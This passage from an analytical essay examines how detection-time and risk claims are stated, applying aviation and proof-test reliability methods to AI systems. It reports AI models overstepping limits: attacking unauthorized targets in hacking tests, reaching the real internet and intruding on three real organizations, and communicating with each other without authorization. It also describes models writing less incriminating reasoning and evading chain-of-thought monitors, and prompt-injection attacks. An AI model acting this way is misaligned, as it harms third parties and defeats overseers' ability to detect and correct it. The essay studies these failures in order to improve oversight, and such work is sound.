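The 2022 proposal would have applied the limit of one in 1,000 to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, except where meeting it was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if four or five failures had to coincide. The FAA agreed to move the general limit into guidance, as one possible way of complying. The binding limit now covers only catastrophes that result from two failures.

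The manufacturer must eliminate other latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize the time they stay hidden. At Garmin's request, the final rule waives this requirement if the system would still meet the average-risk limits with the latent failure present. The exception is sensible because a flight with the fault is then no riskier than the rules allow for an average flight.

The advisory group wanted the latent-failure probability to be "on the order of" one in 1,000. With that wording, a manufacturer with a probability of one in 500 might have argued that it was close enough. The FAA and Transport Canada dissented, arguing that the phrase would defeat the purpose of a clear limit, and the final rule omits it.

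Many objections were about differences from European rules, which had included similar limits since 2020. Manufacturers and foreign regulators warned that two sets of criteria would duplicate work, and the FAA brought its text closer to the European one. Garmin also questioned whether specific-risk limits were worth their cost for systems that had never had them. The FAA replied that manufacturers already had to meet the European rule, so the extra cost was minimal. This reply addresses the cost the American rule adds, but not whether such limits are worth their total cost.

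The FAA acknowledged in its proposal that frequent, invasive checks beside the runway could increase the risk of incorrect maintenance, and that a longer interval might be safer in such cases. A limit on how long a failure can stay hidden works only if airlines carry out the inspections, so the final rule requires manufacturers to list the necessary inspections among the airplane's airworthiness limitations.

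### Known failure modes

A proof test limits how long a fault can stay hidden only if the test can reveal that fault. For a valve, engineers can list the ways it fails and estimate how often each occurs. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate a test's coverage, the share of faults it reveals, by multiplying each failure mode's share of all faults by the chance that the test reveals it and adding the results. The failure modes' shares can come from databases of past equipment failures. If 70% of a valve's faults make it stick and 30% make it leak, a partial test that reveals 95% of the sticking faults and none of the leaks has a coverage of about 67%.

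Nobody has a comparable list for a large language model. Testers can measure how well their tests find known failures, but the calculation leaves out unknown failure modes, so the result will be too high. Running the same prompts every month is also closer to the pessimistic meaning of coverage, in which a fault that escapes the first test escapes all the others. If a model can recognize a test, the test no longer reproduces the conditions of real use.

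Lundteigen reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. Training data define the intended behavior only implicitly, engineers can't review a trained model the way they review ordinary code, and the model may behave unexpectedly if its training was incomplete. A 2024 technical document from the international standards bodies identifies some ways to address these problems, and work has begun to turn it into a formal standard.

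Programmable controllers are a partial precedent. When they arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety work, partly because software faults could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered them. In response, the standard restricts programming languages, tools and working methods, more strictly at higher levels. It doesn't rely on the PFD alone, because the PFD leaves out some kinds of failure. The restrictions make programs easier to check, which is much harder to do for a trained model.

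### Stable rates

The PFD formulas assume that faults arise at a constant rate, so on average a fault begins halfway between two tests. Plant operators can check the rate against their own records. Lundteigen describes how they recalculate the PFD from observed failures and shorten the test interval if the result is too high.

Faults in a learned system may instead arrive with updates. If a supplier releases a new version the day after each yearly test, every fault in it stays hidden for almost a full year, and the average PFD is about twice what the formula gives for the same number of faults. A developer can avoid this delay by also testing after every update. But repairing a model is less dependable than repairing a valve, because retraining it to remove one fault may introduce another.

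A change in the failure rate invalidates estimates of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), but it doesn't alter the limit on how long a fault can stay hidden, provided the test can reveal that fault.

### Independence

Aviation engineers can claim a risk of one in a billion by multiplying larger probabilities that they can measure, but this works only if the failures are independent. The FAA's guidance therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

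This policy would transfer well to AI systems. If a developer uses one language model to check another, and both come from the same base model, the same misleading input may cause errors in both. Under the aviation policy, the pair would count as one safeguard until someone showed that their errors were unrelated.

Aviation also has a method for failures whose probability is impractical to calculate, such as jams of the flight controls. The FAA exempts these jams from its numerical requirements and instead requires the manufacturer to assume that a jam has happened, at any position the control normally reaches, and show that the airplane can still land safely. Any further failures that could prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of at most one in 1,000.

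A company could treat a software agent in the same way, by assuming that the agent will sometimes try to delete the wrong files and relying on a separate filter to block those attempts. The filter can be ordinary software with a short list of permitted folders, so engineers can test it much as they would test a valve, by sending it a forbidden request and checking that the request is blocked.

Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden deletion once in 1,000 tasks, and the filter is down without anyone noticing one day in 1,000. If the two are independent, the average risk is one wrongful deletion in a million tasks. But on a day when the filter is down, an agent that runs 500 tasks has a 39% chance of making at least one wrongful deletion. If the fault is one that a test can detect, testing the filter every hour and stopping the agent when a test fails would limit the exposure to about 21 tasks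 and reduce that chance to about 2%.

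## Writing and judging an AI safety claim

The company with the file filter could tell its customers that its agent wrongly deletes a file once in a million tasks. That is true on average, but it leaves out the risk on a day when the filter is down and how long a broken filter can go unnoticed. The hourly test limits that time, so the company should mention the test in its claim.

### The parts of a complete claim

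A complete claim about detection has eight parts.

1. *The unsafe event.* Two people reading the same log will agree on whether an agent deleted a file outside its permitted folders. They may not agree on whether it "behaved unsafely".
2. *The start of the clock.* Suppose a fault enters service on day 0, deletes its first file on day 40, draws a complaint on day 43, and comes to light on day 45. The delay is 45 days from the start of the fault, five from the first deletion and two from the complaint.
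3. *The deadline t and the probability δ*, which the planner derives from the largest tolerable harm.
4. *The population.* A probability of 1% can refer to defects, systems, customers or days. A filter with an independent 1% chance of failing each day has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year.
5. *The detection floor and other assumptions*, such as independent trials, or customers who use the system as the testers did.
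6. *The evidence and its confidence.* This includes the number of trials, the number of failures, the records that ended before detection, and who graded the results.
7. *The exposure allowed meanwhile.* In 90 days an agent might carry out 900 tasks or 900 million.
8. *What happens at the deadline.* If nothing happens, an undiscovered defect stays in service, and the claim doesn't limit the harm it does afterwards.

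Readers can easily confuse δ with the confidence level. In "at most 5% of defects stay hidden for 90 days, at 95% confidence", δ is 5% and describes the defects, while the 95% describes the test. More testing can raise the confidence, but only a better detector can reduce the share of defects that stay hidden.

### 99% of defects, or every defect with 99% probability

"We find 99% of defects within 30 days" can describe a detector that always finds the same 99 out of 100 defects and never finds the other one. "We find every defect within 30 days with 99% probability" is a stronger claim, because it holds for any defect a critic might name. If T is the number of days taken to find a defect, the stronger claim is that P(T > 30) ≤ 0.01 for each defect separately, while the weaker claim is that the average of these probabilities over all defects is at most 0.01.

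The stronger claim implies the weaker, but Markov's inequality gives only a limited result in the other direction. If the average chance of a miss is 1%, at most 2% of defects can have a 50% or greater chance of being missed, but those defects may be impossible to find.

In a single search through many defects, both kinds of detector miss about one in 100. Repeating the search shows the difference between them, as it does for the two meanings of test coverage. The difference also matters in two other situations.

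An attacker who can choose which weakness to exploit will look for one that the detector never finds. A guarantee that the detector finds 99% of defects offers no protection against that attacker, but a guarantee that it has a 99% chance of finding each defect still applies to whichever one the attacker chooses.

The other is a defect that many customers share. Suppose 100,000 customers run the same program, each with its own monitor. If the monitors can never find 1% of defects, a given defect has a 1% chance of staying hidden in all 100,000 copies. If instead each monitor has an independent 99% chance of finding any defect, about 1,000 monitors will miss it and 99,000 will find it, so the supplier can warn everyone.

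Even if the stronger claim is true, the detector may still miss some defects. With 100 defects and an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

### Rewriting an average

Suppose a company announces, "We find unsafe behavior in 14 days on average." It planted 200 defects in copies of its agent and found 196 of them, after an average of 14 days. The other four were still hidden when the test ended on day 90.

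The 14 days are an average over the 196 defects that the company found. Counting the other four at 90 days each, the least they can have taken, gives (196 × 14 + 4 × 90)/200, or 15.5 days. The true mean could be far higher:

| Time to find the last four defects | Mean over all 200 (days) |
|---|---|
| 90 days each | 15.5 |
| Ten years each | 87 |
| A hundred years each | 744 |
| Never | infinite |

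The test can't distinguish these cases, because all four would look the same on day 90. Fitting an exponential curve would hide the problem. The records contain 196 detections over 3,104 days of observation, which gives an estimated mean detection time of 15.8 days. An exponential detector with that mean would leave an average of 0.7 out of 200 defects hidden at day 90, but this detector left four.

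The company can make a claim about day 90 without knowing the mean. It missed four of the 200 planted defects, or 2%. If the true miss rate were 4.5%, it would miss four or fewer only 5% of the time. The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about 4.5% of defects of this kind stay hidden for 90 days.

To claim a miss rate of at most 1% instead of 4.5%, the company would have to plant 913 defects and miss no more than four. If its detector misses 2% of defects, it would miss about 18 of them, so a larger test would probably confirm that the detector isn't good enough.

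The company should also search again for the four defects it missed, using fresh copies of the agent. If every defect has the same independent 2% chance of escaping, the company has a 92% chance of finding all four. If it misses all four again, they are almost certainly hard for this detector, and the company can claim that it finds most defects, but not that it has a high probability of finding each one.

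Here is a fuller version, with invented details for the parts that the announcement left out:

"We planted 200 defects, each of which makes the agent delete a file outside its permitted folders at least once in 1,000 tasks. We estimate, with 95% confidence, that at most 4.5% of such defects stay hidden for 90 days after entering service. We assume that natural defects are no harder to find than the planted ones. An agent carries out at most 100 tasks a day, so a defect can affect at most 9,000 tasks in that time. On day 90 the agent loses its permission to delete files until it passes a separate inspection."

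This claim is less attractive than "14 days on average", but a customer can use it. A customer who can't tolerate 9,000 tasks with a defective agent knows to ask for a lower limit or an earlier inspection, and one who doubts that the planted defects resemble natural ones knows which assumption to challenge.

### A benchmark that counts every failure

Most published tests of AI models report an average success rate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also measure how consistently models succeed. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. They used these answers to estimate the chance that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, which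 takes 16 correct answers.

The five best models answered about 97% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% on the 16-answer measure. If every question had the same independent 97% chance of a correct answer on each try, that average would be about 61%. The actual average is higher because failures cluster on particular questions.

Three of the 18 models show how differently those failures can be distributed:

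| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answers nearly all questions correctly every time and fails the others every time, so asking again hardly helps. It is like a detector that finds 98% of defects and never finds the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often switches between right and wrong answers to the same question, so asking again helps it more, if someone can tell which answer is right. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the average shortfall across all 18 models to questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest to inconsistent answers.

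What counts as a failure also affects the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries. Counting refusals as failures, as the benchmark does, lowers its 16-answer score from 67.4% to 63.0%. This scoring rule is reasonable for testing whether a model is useful, but a refusal might count as a safe outcome in a safety claim.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. Six tries are also too few to support a strong claim about any one question. A model that gets a question right on all six tries could still fail it up to 39% of the time, at 95% confidence.

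### OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra

A *system card* is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains claims that vary widely in quality.

One of the better safety claims concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks from its earlier competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader knows which event the estimate covers, where the attacks came from and how many attempts the attacker gets.

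But an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts doesn't determine what a more persistent attacker could achieve. If every scenario is equally vulnerable and attempts are independent, 150 attempts would succeed 59% of the time. If attacks always succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest, the rate would stay at 8.5%. Counting the scenarios in which an attack has succeeded after one, ten and 15 attempts helps show which case is closer to the truth, but an operator who expects thousands of attempts needs a longer test.

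In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment, which the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. If Astra had n runs, the upper bound on its attack rate in exercises of this kind is about 3/n. OpenAI cautions that the zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Six days after publication, it revised the card to expand on such limitations.

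The least complete claim is also one of the most prominent. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and reports in the card's overview that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehavior as Sol. The ratio would be the same whether flags fell from 2,000 to 1,000 or from two to one, so an operator who wants to know how often to expect trouble needs the rate.

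The number of flags also depends on how much misbehavior the monitor catches. The monitor relies partly on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before acting. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior and 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean no improvement. Astra also did better in tests based on its actions, such as the hacking exercises, so some of the improvement is probably real, but estimating its size from the flags requires knowing the monitor's catch rate for each model.

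### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has stated its overall conclusions about risk mostly in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) presents a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, would do much to bring about a later catastrophe. This conclusion identifies an event and a population, the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, but it gives no value of δ and no time limit.

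The format helps critics. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 divides its argument into numbered claims, one of which is that the model can't undermine the tests of its own alignment. A critic who rejects that claim can see that the test results lose much of their value. Anthropic also published two reviews with the pilot report, an internal one and an independent one by the evaluation organization METR. It showed METR's reviewers the passages it had removed from the public version.

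Reviews of this kind can show how much evidence supports a rating. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined Anthropic's rating of the risk from models that automate research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if all 16 had agreed and were a random sample of a large workforce, up to 17% of it could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The survey also measures staff opinions of the model, which may differ from what it can do.

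A verbal rating such as "very low" can cover large changes in risk. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, it also rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models (*System Card*, 2026). These ratings don't show whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. Also in June, Anthropic corrected the summary of another system card, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the main text had "very low".

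In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", later explaining that this reflected increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also lowered its confidence in an older claim. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged.

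This fault took about eleven months to detect. In February, while it was still hidden, Anthropic published a "very low" rating for biological and chemical risk without considering these platforms as a source of risk. It has now corrected that rating to "low". The error was in the original claim's assumptions, since no amount of testing on other platforms would have revealed a missing filter on these.

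Anthropic then had a model search the old transcripts, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. They found no clear misuse in those 62. To estimate how many harmful transcripts the model missed, they would also need to read a random sample of the ones it didn't flag. The Next Web reports that discovering the problem made Anthropic think other unknown problems of this kind were more likely.

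### A detection time of one day or three months

The cybersecurity incidents show that a measured time to safety depends heavily on when the measurement starts. In tests, some Claude models that were supposed to attack fictional companies reached the real internet and broke into the systems of three real organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest incident was in April. The company began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and had identified all three incidents by July 24.

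Detection took one day from the start of the review, but about three months from the earliest incident. Almost all the delay came before the review began, so a faster review would have made little difference. The two organizations Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

Six of the 141,006 runs in the review involved these incidents, or about one in 23,500. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar (2026) asked which period, models and kinds of test the runs covered. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the rate applies to next year's tests. If most of the runs had no open route to the internet, the rate among those that did would be much higher.

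In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists monitoring rates for the company's internal traffic that range from 100% down to 0.02%. At 0.02%, a monitor that recognizes every unsafe act it sees will catch its first one after about 5,000 unsafe acts on average, but there is about a 5% chance that it will catch none of the first 15,000.

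An alarm is only useful if people believe it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer. Measuring detection time only up to the first automatic flag would leave out this delay. For its tests, Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks a suspected escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This account makes clear what happens on detection, and adding the share of escape attempts that the monitor catches would let readers calculate the remaining risk.

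### When the reporting clocks start

Two state laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents with *frontier models*, the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days "of discovering" it. Under the reporting section of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*). Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

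Neither law counts its deadline from the incident itself, so neither limits the time to discovery. A developer that discovers an incident after three years and reports it the next day has met both deadlines. Summaries can obscure this. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill described the deadline as 15 days from the incident. Under that rule, any developer that took 16 days to discover an incident would have been in breach.

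The incidents in Anthropic's tests illustrate the difference. The earliest was in April, but counting from July 24, the deadline would have been August 8 in California and July 27 in New York. These incidents might not have qualified. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists categories for California that include a catastrophic risk that materializes and a loss of control that causes death or injury.

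New York's "reasonable belief" wording prevents a company that has the facts from causing delay by putting off a formal decision. It doesn't settle whose knowledge counts. Casar cites OpenAI's report that an internal team saw unauthorized communication between models in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. Under a discovery rule, lawyers could argue about whether the clock started when that team saw the communication or later.

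A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. But a deadline that runs from the incident could discourage searching too, because a company that found an incident from last year in its old records would be reporting its own violation. It would be better to limit the time to discovery by requiring searches at fixed intervals, as proof tests do for valves, and to keep the reporting deadline tied to discovery.

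The laws will at least produce some data on delays. Both require each report to include the date of the incident. Regulators can compare this with the date of the report to estimate the time to discovery, to within 15 days in California and three days in New York if developers meet the deadlines. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the California reports through records requests, and New York also exempts its own from disclosure. But both states will publish annual reports, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. These annual reports could include the number of incidents that took more than 30, 90 or 365 days to discover. These counts would still leave out every incident that nobody had discovered yet.

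### Numbers or words

Some people who assess AI risks have good reasons to prefer ratings such as "low" to probabilities. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by misaligned models from which to estimate a rate, so a figure such as 0.3% a year would come from judgment. Readers may remember the figure and forget that. They may also multiply it by other guesses or treat a change from 0.3% to 0.2% as progress, which they are less likely to do with a word.

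People can also change a rating to reflect doubts that nobody knows how to quantify. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff had argued on both sides, according to The Next Web's account of a review of the draft by one of Anthropic's own models. Choosing the more cautious word was sensible, whereas a calculated probability might have stayed the same.

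Describing a risk in words can mislead readers as much as giving a falsely precise number. Two people can agree that a risk is "very low" when one means one in 100 and the other means one in a million, and they will notice only if somebody asks for a number. A company can also keep using the same word while the risk rises severalfold. Defining the words numerically would help. Aviation regulators do this for "remote", so a manufacturer and a regulator who disagree about whether a failure is remote have to argue about the evidence.

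The charge of false precision applies mainly to single figures without a range. "At most 4.5%, at 95% confidence" allows for the luck involved in testing only 200 defects, but not for the possibility that natural defects are harder to find than planted ones. If natural defects are three times as likely to stay hidden, the limit rises to about 13.5%, and planting more defects of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. The charge therefore also applies to any confidence level quoted without its assumptions. The remedy is to state the assumptions and show how the answer changes when they fail.

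Numbers work best for the parts of a claim that tests and records can cover. For the rest, a reasoned judgment in words is often more honest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the risk labels as the least interesting content in the document and the specific accounts of incidents and gaps as more useful. A developer that can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still publish the share of traffic it monitors, how long each known incident went unnoticed, and the time from an alarm to a shutdown. It can measure all of these, and an auditor with access to the logs can check them.
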